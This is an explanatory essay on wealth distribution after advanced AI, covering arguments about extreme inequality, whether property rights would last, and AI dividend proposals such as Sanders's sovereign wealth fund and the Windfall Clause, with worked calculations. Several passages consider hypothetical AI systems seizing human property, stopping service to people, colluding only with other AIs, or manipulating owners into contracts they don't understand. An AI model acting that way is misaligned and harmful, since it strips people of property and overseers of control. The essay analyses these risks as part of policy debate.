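Trammell and Patel predict that without heavy redistribution, a few patient investors will end up owning nearly everything. Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, a long reply to their essay, lists what has to be true for this to happen. Four of the assumptions are in the essay itself:

- AI makes the world more stable, so families can pass on wealth for generations.
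- Capital keeps earning high returns, and the largest investors get the best opportunities.
- AI and robots can replace all human labour.
- Governments do little redistribution.

Mowshowitz finds four more that the essay leaves unstated:

- Humanity survives and thrives.
- People, not AI systems, own most of the capital.
- People still make their own decisions and invest sensibly, although AI systems far outthink them.
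- Property claims hold indefinitely and at any scale, even for someone who owns a galaxy.

The essay's main remedy, a global tax on capital, also requires a human government that can make the richest owners pay.

Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows if all of this is true, but considers such a world very unlikely. *Dos Capital* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal ownership in a world of superhuman AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Trammell and Patel present their essay as an exploration of what follows from Piketty's model, so the criticism is about how likely their outcome is, not about their logic.

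*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (Kulveit 2026) shows how unlikely a conclusion becomes when it depends on many such assumptions. If it depends on ten, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the conclusion has a 0.6 percent chance. Mowshowitz's eight assumptions would have a combined chance of 43 percent even if each were 90 percent likely. These calculations treat the assumptions as independent, but they are related. If people keep control of AI, they are also more likely to survive, to own most of the capital and to invest it sensibly.

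Mowshowitz also doubts that extreme inequality could last politically. If voters stayed in charge, they would probably tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If voters lost control, the people or AI systems in power would decide who owned what. History gives some reason to doubt that voters would take the fortunes. When European countries extended the vote to people without property, many of the rich feared that the poor would take everything, and mostly that didn't happen. But those voters had a good reason to let people keep much of what they earned, because their economies needed people to work hard and start businesses. Trammell and Patel point out that full automation would remove that reason.

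### What happened to landed aristocracies

In many societies before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class owned most of the capital and ran the government. Factories, railways and canals needed huge investments, and landowners had the money. Yet within one or two centuries they had lost their dominant position. People who live on capital income in an AI economy could lose their position in a similar way, even if nobody breaks the law.

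Part of the reason is that much of the growth came from new firms, in which landowners often hadn't invested. Landowners also understood farming better than industry. They knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus as rent. But they couldn't tell what a factory on the same land would earn, so the factory's owner kept much of the profit. Human investors would probably know even less about businesses founded and run by AI systems. If the law let AI systems own property, they could keep part of the profit and reinvest it.

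How much this matters depends on the size of that part. In the table, total capital grows by 25 percent a year and people own all of it at the start. AI systems keep a fixed part of the new capital that people's investments produce, and reinvest everything they own.

| Part that AI systems keep | People's share of all capital after 30 years | Growth of people's own capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 760-fold |
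| 10% | 55% | 440-fold |
| 50% | 4% | 34-fold |

If AI systems kept only 1 percent, people's share would take about 350 years to fall by half. If they kept half, people would own very little of the economy after 30 years, although they would be far richer than before. People might lose practical control sooner, because managers usually know much more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know even more.

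However, the comparison with aristocracies has a serious weakness. Industrialists could own property and keep what they earned, while AI systems today can't own anything. If every AI system faithfully served its owner, the AI economy would resemble an Industrial Revolution in which the factory owners all worked for the local duke, who would have done very well as a result.

The history is also less clear than the comparison suggests. Some noble families lost their political power but kept their money, and their heirs are still rich, while others lost both. Looking only at today's wealthy nobles overstates how well the class did, because eighteenth-century Europe had several million nobles and few of their descendants can live on rents.

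The aristocracy's decline may also have had causes other than industrial competition. Piketty, in *About Capital, Socialism and Ideology*, attributes the end of aristocratic privilege largely to revolutions and peasant revolts, such as those in France in 1788 and 1789. If Piketty is right, the aristocracy declined largely because other people stopped accepting its claims, which makes its decline weaker evidence that markets alone would dispossess human owners. Future owners might be safer from revolt than French nobles were, since a robotic army could protect them without popular support.

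### Would today's property law fit such a world?

In *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine an AI that can do everything while people still control it and the property law of 2025 still applies. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such an AI. If they kept control, he expects their ideas about property would change considerably as goods became abundant.

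Property rules have changed greatly in the past when people began to live and produce differently. *The case for AI property rights* (Assadi, 2026) describes hunter-gatherer groups that require a successful hunter to share the kill, and that ridicule, exclude or sometimes murder one who refuses. Many societies once let people legally own slaves, but none does now. An owner in 2026 therefore can't assume that a very different economy would keep the same rules.

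Thompson also questions whether ownership would matter, because AI that can do every job can provide everyone with food, clothing and every imaginable service, whoever owns the robots. Mowshowitz objects that low prices don't help people who have no pay and no assets. Someone would still have to decide to give them things, through the government or as charity.

Thompson thinks they might still have paid work. Like Imas, Thompson points out that as farm work declined, it gave way to jobs that would have been hard to imagine beforehand. Thompson expects people to keep inventing valued work because they want things from other people, including art, conversation and courtship. Cheap labour might even bring back intricate buildings like the old cathedrals, which became too expensive as workers grew more productive. Thompson argues that anyone who thinks people in an abundant world would still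 envy the rich should also accept that they would still want each other's work.

Work that customers still want humans to do could give people an income if their shares became worthless, but only if those customers could pay. If most people lost their claims to capital, they could still sell each other services such as haircuts and singing, but they would also need land, food and energy, and might have to outbid the owners of machines for them. Such work would therefore replace only part of what people lost.

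### Why property might last

In a gradual takeoff, there would be no obvious point at which to cancel existing claims. At each stage, pension funds, banks and governments would depend on the same registers of shares and land as they did the year before. Governments would also have reason to honour claims because they need investors to lend to them and profits to tax. So would AI developers, which need enforceable contracts for chips and electricity, and whose founders and employees own a lot of shares. If developers succeed in making AI that obeys the law, it will respect property unless someone changes the law.

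Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues that even AI systems with goals of their own would have reason to respect human property. When one group takes everything from another, everyone else has to worry about being next, and that worry stops them working and investing. Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it all, and Alaska couldn't stop them. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards.

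Seizing property can have severe consequences, as it did in Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized crops and banned private trade. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. But Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse.

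The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the economy needed. Filan objects that the economy wouldn't need people's work after full automation. AI systems could take property from people who produce nothing without disrupting production. They could also adopt a rule protecting any AI that still did useful work, so that those AIs wouldn't have to worry about losing their own property next.

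Assadi replies that every AI may become obsolete in turn. Suppose AI systems vary in strength and all have savings. If the strong ones take people's property because people are useless, the weak ones can expect the same treatment once better models replace them, so they would oppose the first seizure. This argument works only if AI keeps improving and older systems can't simply upgrade themselves. Filan thinks AI systems may be much easier to upgrade than people, in which case they would have less to fear.

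AI systems might also agree to respect each other's property and nobody else's. Assadi doubts that "AIs against humans" would be the natural dividing line if many kinds of AI had worked for years in companies alongside people. Mowshowitz thinks it could well be, because powerful groups have often taken the wealth of groups that had money but no power, while still respecting property rights among themselves.

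Assadi's historical examples suggest that the speed of the takeoff matters. British rulers let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948. In Tasmania, by contrast, a society with far more advanced technology arrived suddenly, shared no legal system with the native population and took everything. Assadi concludes that AI systems are more likely to respect human property if they join the economy gradually, and puts the chance of a sudden, software-driven explosion in AI ability at 5 to 10 percent.

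The law could give AI systems a stake in the existing order. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let people and AI systems get used to trading, making each less likely to attack the other. A discussion of the paper raises the problem that capable AI systems might soon own everything. According to that discussion, whether this happens depends partly on whether people keep a comparative advantage in producing some goods. The proposal therefore fits an intermediate takeoff better than an extreme one. Assadi's version doesn't need people to work, but their share of capital could still shrink as in the table above.

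### Political power without work

People who own little depend on politics more than on property law. According to one theory of democracy, the vote spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. If so, people might lose their political power once nobody needs their work. Rudolf's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly warns that society would have less incentive to care about people.

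Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this. People have power if others need them for production or if they can cause enough damage. AI may make the second kind of power more widespread, for instance by helping more people engineer biological weapons. Trammell and Patel hope that a political system could give everyone enough power to demand a say without giving anyone enough to devastate the world. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to come from work. When work became less physical, people could go to the gym instead of returning to the fields.

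The argument shows that democracy doesn't logically require workers, but it is less convincing as an account of how ordinary people would keep their influence. A government that feared home-made viruses would try hard to stop its citizens from making them, and AI surveillance would help. Mowshowitz, drawing on Kulveit, expects people's share of the capacity for violence to fall towards zero along with their share of capital, so their threats would stop working. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a robotic military could make revolutions much easier to suppress, and they don't expect democracy to survive by default.

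Laws that people pass while their work still matters could be more useful than threats. During an intermediate takeoff, soldiers can still refuse orders, engineers can resign and voters can set rules about who commands AI systems. Those rules might remain in force after people lose this leverage, but someone, or some AI, would have to enforce them.

### How owners could lose their claims

Forecasts about inherited fortunes depend on ownership claims being honoured for a long time, and small yearly risks add up. If claims had a 2 percent chance of failing each year, they would have about a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years, and about a 10 percent chance of lasting the 113 years that a more patient family needed to overtake one with a hundred times its wealth.

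Ownership claims could fail if a state takes the assets, if a small group in control of AI ignores other owners, or if AI systems stop serving people. The table shows what each would mean for private owners and for citizens whose government owns shares on their behalf.

| What happens | Private owners, including people with pensions | Citizens with a public stake |
|---|---|---|
| A state takes the assets | Lose, unless it compensates them | Gain or keep their stake at home, but lose what they own in that state from abroad |
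| A small group ignores other owners | Lose, unless they belong to the group | Lose |
| AI systems stop serving people | Lose, including any group that was in charge | Lose |

A state that took AI shares from their owners would probably start with foreigners, who can't vote there. Norway's state fund and the Qatar Investment Authority could lose their American AI shares this way. Among domestic owners, founders and large shareholders would lose the most money. A household with a few hundred dollars in stocks might gain more than it lost if the state shared the proceeds. Trammell and Patel describe an extreme version in which the state owns all capital, AI entrepreneurs still compete, and citizens receive cash.

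Owners can partly protect themselves by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one becomes hostile, and the investor reinvests all returns in the other. At a 5 percent return, it takes around a decade for the investor to have twice as much capital in the other country as in the hostile one. At a 100 percent return, it takes less than a year. But owners can't move existing data centres and power plants, so a state that acted without warning could still take a lot.

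Shareholders receive profits because directors decide to pay dividends and courts can enforce shareholders' rights. If a small group of executives or officials commanded AI systems that could run the economy and defend it, they could stop paying shareholders without cancelling anyone's shares. A billionaire with shares in a rival company could lose as completely as a retired teacher with an index fund. Mowshowitz expects that most such groups would share some of their wealth but keep control, so other people might live comfortably without any right to what they received.

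The group would first have to get control of the AI without employees, directors, governments or rival companies stopping it. That would be difficult in an intermediate takeoff, when the group would still need many people to cooperate. It would be much easier if one company or government were far ahead and AI did most of the building and supervising of other AI.

If AI systems stopped serving people, they might seize what they wanted, and people could lose their lives as well as their property. People could also lose their property legally. Kulveit compares people dealing with AI to five-year-olds dealing with adults, who understand the world far better and can change what a child wants. A much more capable AI might persuade owners to sign contracts they didn't understand. The law protects children by restricting what adults may do to them, and people might need similar protection from AI.

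Even a benevolent AI might ignore existing ownership claims. If it cared about everyone equally, it would have little reason to preserve the distribution of shares that existed when it took charge. A founder could then lose their fortune while people who had never owned shares became better off.

Spreading ownership more widely would therefore protect people against only some of these dangers. A pension fund or a public wealth fund gives people an income if their work loses its value, and owning assets in several countries reduces the harm that any one state can do. But both kinds of fund rely on somebody enforcing their claims. If nobody did, the funds would lose their income, and the public payments that depended on it would stop too.

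## What would an AI dividend pay?

An AI dividend is a regular payment to every citizen, funded from the profits or shares of AI companies. The largest public stake in these companies that an American politician proposed in 2026 would pay each person about $1,000 a year at first, and most other current proposals would pay much less. The amount depends on how large a stake the public gets and how much of it the government pays out each year.

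### Cash, a fund or an account

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everybody, whether or not they work, and a government can fund it from any tax. A public wealth fund is a state-run fund that owns shares for the public and may pay out part of the returns. American politicians usually call it a sovereign wealth fund. Universal basic capital gives each citizen income-earning assets of their own.

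Suppose a government has $20,000 of shares for each citizen, and the shares return 5 percent a year. It could keep the shares in a fund and send everyone $1,000 a year, or put them into personal accounts, where they would earn the same amount. People could leave the accounts to their children, but they could also sell the shares to pay a hospital bill and have nothing left when they lost their jobs. Richer households would probably buy many of those shares. Nobody could sell their part of a fund, but a later government could stop the payments.

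### Two early plans

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The promise costs each company little if they all sign before anyone knows which of them will earn such profits. Courts could enforce it as a contract. In an illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output. It owes 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that.

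World output is about $125 trillion, so payments would start when a company's profit reached $125 billion. Nvidia's after-tax profit is running at about $261 billion a year. If Nvidia had signed the clause, it would owe about $1.4 billion, or 17 cents for each person in the world. A company whose profit equaled 5 percent of world output would owe about $1 trillion, or $120 per person. The clause is a kind of insurance against an extreme outcome and would raise very little money at today's profits.

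Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed something much larger in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large American companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their value, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land. Altman assumed that companies and land would together be worth $160 trillion after a decade of growth, then subtracted 15 percent because the tax would lower their value. The tax would then raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

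Altman still prefers ownership to cash. In May 2026 he said that fixed cash payments alone wouldn't be enough, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

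### Voluntary stakes

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy, according to The Decoder.

By July, OpenAI had reportedly suggested that it give the government 5 percent of its shares and that other AI companies give similar stakes. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the others had indicated they would take part. A person familiar with the matter described the conversations as very preliminary in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that the two sides had by then been talking for over a year without setting terms.

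Members of the administration disagreed about where such shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund (Semafor, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*). Vice President JD Vance said that Trump favoured "pre-distribution" over giving away cash (Morales, 2026, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). Pre-distribution means giving people assets in advance instead of redistributing income afterwards.

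The government already owns shares in several companies, including a 9.9 percent stake in Intel. Fortune (2026) reports that the government had invested about $27 billion in such stakes by July, and quotes the White House adviser Kevin Hassett describing them as "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

Some companies and founders have announced gifts. The U.S. Treasury accepts large donations of listed shares for Trump Accounts. In October, Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5 percent of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rose by half above a baseline, somewhat like the rising rates of the Windfall Clause. Diamandis (2026) calculates in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* that this fund and a gift from Elon Musk to American children together equal about two days of the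 country's pay.

### Half the shares, by law

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the shares of every company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies would pay in shares within 90 days. New companies would pay when their sales reached the threshold.

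Companies would have to separate their AI business from any other businesses, so that the public would own half of Google's AI operations and none of its unrelated ones. The fund would receive its half in proportion to the shares outstanding, apparently so that it got votes as well as profits. It is unclear how that would work with the single share that gives Anthropic's founders most of the votes.

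A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. No more than four members could belong to the same party. The commission would use the fund's votes to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Each year the fund would pay 5 percent of its market value to the Treasury, for direct payments and for services such as housing and health care.

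Nearly seven in ten Americans support a compulsory transfer from AI firms (Diamant (2026), *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*). But Congress has not passed Sanders's bill, and he would have to reintroduce it after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders said Altman was "not enthusiastic" about sharing AI profits when they met (NPR, *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*). A separate bill would tax AI tokens and spend the money on construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov (2026), *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

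### From a stake to a yearly payment

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5 percent payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,014 for each of roughly 345 million Americans. The table shows the same 5 percent payout for smaller stakes.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the largest AI firms (Sanders) | $7 trillion | $1,014 |
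| 5% of the same firms | $700 billion | $101 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, if all Americans shared it | $70 billion | $10 |
| 5% of OpenAI, at a valuation of $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $6 |
| Existing federal stakes, at cost | $27 billion | $4 |

A dividend of $1,014 would use up the fund's whole $350 billion payout, so any money for housing or health care would have to come out of the dividend. The payout equals about 2.6 percent of American wages and salaries, or about 1.1 percent of GDP. Restoring office workers' income in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues would take 9 percent of GDP. Prospect argues that replacing even a small fraction of American pay lost to AI would quickly cost more than the wealth an AI boom generates.

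Sanders's office cites Alaska's state fund, which invests oil revenue and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. But that fund has about $89 billion for some 740,000 people, or about $120,000 per person. Sanders's fund would have about $20,000 per person, so it would have to pay out a much larger share of its value to give each person $1,000.

Even so, most households would probably come out ahead. The next table uses the same ownership assumptions as the earlier example of a $1 trillion rise in share values. It counts 5 percent of the value of the surrendered shares as lost income and assumes the fund pays out everything in equal cash payments.

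| Wealth group | Yearly income given up per household | Payment received | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $132,000 | $2,600 | −$130,000 |
| Next 9% | $10,700 | $2,600 | −$8,100 |
| Next 40% | $700 | $2,600 | +$1,900 |
| Bottom 50% | $60 | $2,600 | +$2,500 |

Foreign shareholders would bear part of the loss. But these are averages, and a middle-class family with most of its savings in AI stocks could still lose.

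### Paying it out

A share brings in cash only if the company pays a dividend or the owner sells. Suppose a company worth $1,000 billion earns $40 billion a year, pays $10 billion of that to shareholders, and reinvests the rest. A public fund owns 5 percent of the company, a stake worth $50 billion.

If the fund only passes on its dividends, the public gets $0.5 billion a year. If it pays out 5 percent of its value each year, the public gets $2.5 billion, but the fund has to sell $2 billion of shares to do so. The fund's value still grows after those sales if the share price rises 6 percent a year, but shrinks if the price rises only 3 percent.

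None of the leading AI companies pays a dividend close to 5 percent of its share price, so Sanders's fund would have to sell a lot of shares. If it raised the whole $350 billion this way, its sales every year would be more than four times the size of Anthropic's record public offering. Sales that large could push share prices down. They would also return the companies to private owners. If the fund sold 5 percent of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to 18 percent in 20 years, and the public would lose votes as well as shares.

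A tax on profits raises cash directly, so the government needs neither shares nor a fund manager. The federal corporate tax already taxes profits at 21 percent. Shareholders keep the other 79 cents of each dollar, so a 5 percent stake is worth about 4 cents per dollar of pre-tax profit. Raising the tax on these companies from 21 to 25 percent would give the government about the same claim on future profits as OpenAI's proposal.

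The important difference between a profit tax and an equity stake is timing. A profit tax would collect nothing from OpenAI now, since it makes losses, while a 5 percent stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars immediately because investors expect profits later. Nvidia already makes large profits, and half of them would come to about $380 a year per American.

A tax on tokens would raise money even from AI companies that make losses, but their customers might pay it through higher prices. If several equally good companies sold AI to an insurer at cost, as in the earlier example, a $2,000 tax would raise the price from $20,000 to about $22,000. The higher price would also make replacing workers with AI slightly less attractive, which a tax on existing shares doesn't do directly.

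### Why the fund might be worth less than $7 trillion

The $7 trillion estimate uses share values from before the bill becomes law. Halving existing shareholders' stakes wouldn't in itself make the companies less valuable, because the fund would own the other half. But the companies would also have to break up within 90 days, and investors might expect the commission to block profitable products or fear a second tax from Congress. If the companies lost 30 percent of their value for these reasons, the yearly payment would fall to about $710.

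Sanders might accept a smaller dividend. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he argues that the public "must have the ability to slow [AI] down". A commission that slowed AI development to protect workers would be doing part of its job, even though this would probably reduce the dividend.

The AI business of a company such as Google is also hard to value because it has no share price of its own. Outsiders would have to decide how much of the parent company's value came from AI, and the parent would have a reason to attribute as little to AI as possible.

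Altman's yearly levy would affect prices more predictably. In the earlier formula for a share's price, D / (r − g), giving away 2.5 percent of the company every year has the same effect as slower growth, and the price becomes

P = D / (r − g + 0.025)

If the interest rate r exceeds the growth rate g by 4 percentage points, the price falls by 38 percent, compared with the 15 percent that Altman assumed. The same fall in both company and land prices would reduce the payment from $13,500 to about $9,800 per adult. The levy would still raise a great deal, but a government can't work out the revenue by multiplying the tax rate by today's share prices.

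### Less investment in new companies

A surprise tax on existing shares can't discourage investments that people have already made. But Sanders's tax would also apply to future companies, whose investors would know about it in advance.

Suppose investors can put $100 million into an AI start-up that has a one-in-four chance of being worth $600 million and otherwise fails. On average they would get back $150 million. If a successful start-up had to give the public half its shares, they would get back only $75 million on average, and they wouldn't invest. If it had to give the public 5 percent, they would get back $142.5 million on average and would probably still invest.

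The threshold also gives a company with $190 million in AI sales a strong reason to stop growing or to split in two. The bill's rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax cover existing American companies, but investors could still back foreign companies from the start. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

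Sanders argues that the public has a right to a share because AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge. That may justify taking part of the profits, but investors might still stop funding new companies. A lower rate for young companies, or a tax that rose gradually with sales, would address that risk better.

The bill would also face a challenge in court. It calls the transfer an excise tax, probably because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes but not for taxes it collects. The Hoover Institution considers the plan's legal and political feasibility uncertain.

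### When the regulator owns shares

Axios pointed out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about OpenAI's models. The reported offer of a 5 percent stake came days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Prospect suggests that a public fund might best be seen as a way for AI companies to fend off regulation, or even as a bribe.

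If the government holds only a small stake, its direct financial conflict of interest is small too. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4 billion, which matters little to the federal government. Under Sanders's plan, a 10 percent fall across the industry would cost the fund $700 billion and cut everyone's yearly payment by about $100. Voters would notice the cut, and a politician who wanted stricter safety rules would have to defend it. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) makes a similar objection, that public ownership entangles the public interest with corporate profits.

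Sanders would give the votes to an independent commission with strict conflict-of-interest rules and a duty to protect the public. This would give the public more power than a passive stake, but the president would nominate the commissioners, and they would still have to care about the fund's value. Anthropic's existing trust avoids part of this conflict by giving its trustees votes but no financial interest. A public fund can't do the same because it needs a financial interest to pay a dividend.

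Good supervision would help. During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the bank rescue fund a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. Even so, the inspector complained in 2009 that taxpayers weren't learning what banks did with their money. The government's current stakes in companies have none of those safeguards, according to Fortune.

### A bailout in disguise

If millions of people received cheques from AI companies' shares, a government would find it hard to let those companies fail. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give the government a reason to make sure they never fail.

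The bill prohibits using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue the companies with other money or order government agencies to buy their products. Sanders's office also argues that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government wouldn't. Taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares, but the public would own half the companies and so would bear half the loss, and anyone who relied on the yearly payment would lose income.

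Diversification would reduce both the risk and the temptation to rescue a particular company. OpenAI's proposed fund could diversify by owning assets across the economy, but to buy them it would first have to sell some of the AI companies' donated shares.

### Gains in other companies

An AI dividend funded by the wrong companies could miss most of the gains, since competition may pass them on to companies that use AI, such as insurers, and to their customers. Sanders's tax includes chips and data centres as well as AI models, so it would probably cover Nvidia. It wouldn't cover an insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI, or a foreign supplier such as TSMC if it stayed outside the law's reach.

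Altman's 2021 plan handles this problem better than the 2026 proposals for stakes in AI companies. It would tax land and all large companies, so the government wouldn't need to guess who would profit. A higher general tax on capital income would do the same, and might be harder to avoid because companies couldn't escape it by reclassifying their AI sales.

### Could AI profits pay for a full basic income?

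*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive AI would have to become for its profits to pay for a basic income costing 11 percent of GDP. At today's GDP, that would be about $10,000 per person a year. If the government collects 15 percent of the profits from AI capital, AI has to be about six times as productive as existing automation. If it collects a third, three times is enough. Raising the government's share above half reduces the required productivity by much less.

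If the public share of AI profits is 15 percent, paying a dividend of 11 percent of GDP requires AI profits equal to 73 percent of GDP, far more than all capital owners now receive. If the share is a third, the required profits fall to 33 percent of GDP. In Nayebi's model, less competition makes the dividend easier to fund because AI companies earn more economic profit for the government to tax. A government that wanted a large dividend would therefore have a reason to tolerate monopolies, even though their customers would pay higher prices.

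An ordinary tax system would also collect more as the economy grew. Amodei expects that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity". The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues is a useful test of this, because total wages stay at about 60 units while owners' net income rises from 23 to 45.

If the government takes 30 percent of wages and 20 percent of that capital income, its revenue would rise by about 4.5 units without any change in tax rates. Scaled to today's economy, that is $1.4 trillion, or about $4,100 per American, four times the payment from Sanders's fund. Revenue would grow by only 20 percent while output grew by 32 percent, because a larger share of income would come from capital, which the government taxes less than wages.

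The extra 4.5 units would also cover less than half of the roughly 12 units needed to restore office workers' income. To raise the rest from capital, the government would have to increase that tax from 20 to about 36 percent. Owners would then earn about the same after tax on each unit of capital as they did before the boom. They would therefore build less new equipment, and the tax would raise less than calculated here.

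## Why might an AI dividend matter less in an extreme takeoff?

An AI dividend could matter less in an extreme takeoff even if it paid a hundred times as much as it would today. If the economy had grown enough, a government could pay people the same amount from a very small tax, or a few rich donors could fund the payments. The shares behind the dividend might also stop paying, or belong to companies that no longer earned much of the income. But taxes and gifts depend on someone choosing to share, and a person with no wages or savings might have nothing except a public stake.

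### Living on 1 percent of the billionaires' wealth

Rudolf warns that society would have less reason to care about people once AI replaced their work, but doesn't expect material hardship to be the main problem. In Rudolf's calculation, the wealth of American billionaires, measured by what it can buy for human needs, doubles 16 times, making it about 65,500 times as large. One percent of it would then give everyone on Earth about $500,000, compared with less than $8 before the doublings.

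The table shows how long people would have to wait for a one-off gift of this kind.

| Yearly growth of billionaires' wealth | Until 1% gives everyone $10,000 | Until 1% gives everyone $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 360 years | 560 years |
| 15% | 51 years | 79 years |
| 25% | 32 years | 50 years |
| 100% | 10 years | 16 years |

American economic growth reaches 15 percent in the most dramatic scenario from Korinek and colleagues. Even at that rate, someone who lost a job in 2030 would probably die before such small shares of private wealth could support everyone. The abundance argument therefore holds only if the takeoff is both extreme and fast.

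A reader of Rudolf's essay replied that gifts might not be necessary, because tiny savings would probably be enough for a comfortable life as long as people kept control of AI. At a 25 percent return, $1,000 would grow to about $800,000 in 30 years. That doesn't help the quarter of Americans who have no wealth or owe more than they own. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* half-jokingly reassures them that even if a few people ended up owning nearly everything, the worst outcome for anyone else would be owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because he has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth.

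But people don't always share wealth when they can. World output is already about $15,000 per person, more than enough to end extreme poverty, yet extreme poverty still exists. Gifts to distant strangers also depend on a culture of giving, which AI could change in ways nobody can predict. Governments might be more reliable than donors, but Rudolf notes that only about 13 percent of people live in liberal democracies, and that even those democracies would struggle to extend a basic income to foreigners. An American AI dividend would have the same limitation.

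*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes how private giving could in theory become permanent. Robot owners who value each other's cooperation might refuse to cooperate with any owner who stops making yearly gifts to people who own no robots. But a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

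Abundance also wouldn't give everyone the things that stay scarce, such as beautiful beaches or a decisive say in how society uses AI. People with $500,000 each would still lose any auction for these to someone with trillions, and a small dividend wouldn't change that. So abundance weakens the case for a dividend meant to pay for basic needs more than it weakens the case for a public stake large enough to give people influence.

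### If shareholders stop getting paid

A dividend from AI shares ends if a government, a small group or AI systems stop honouring those shares. The essay *on owning galaxies* blames "a huge lack of imagination" for the belief that today's AI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* accepts that public policy has the same weakness. If AI seized all physical capital, it would set people's incomes at whatever level it liked, possibly zero, and "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant".

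The risk that an AI dividend won't be enforced is a good reason not to expect too much from it, but it isn't a good reason to prefer alternatives such as private savings or a basic income, which also depend on enforcement. If there were a 50 percent chance that all such claims would fail together, the expected value of each would fall by half, and their ranking would stay the same.

They might not all fail together, though. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study an economy in which an AI owns all the capital but a human government can still tax it. The AI reinvests most of what it produces and uses the rest for its own purposes. Nobody earns wages, and people buy only a small part of the output, so taxes on wages and consumption would raise little and the government has to tax the AI's capital directly.

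Korinek and Lockwood compare this capital to a growing tree. A heavy harvest gives people more now but leaves a smaller tree. In their simplest version, the best tax rate is

τ = 1 − β

where β is the weight that people give to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4 percent a year. That is 4 percent of the capital itself, including the year's growth, so it is much heavier than a 4 percent tax on profits.

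The best rate is higher if people are less willing to wait for their income. In another version, the AI's capital would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax, and the best rate is about 11 percent. If the AI starts with $1,000 of capital for each person, the 4 percent tax would pay each person $48 in the first year, and the payment would then grow by 15 percent a year. The 11 percent tax would pay about $127 in the first year, but the payment would then grow by only 7 percent a year, so the lower tax would pay more after about 14 years.

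People could lose all their shares and still receive an income, as long as a government kept the power to tax. But an AI that had taken all the capital would probably not keep paying taxes unless it was built to obey the law or people could still force it to.

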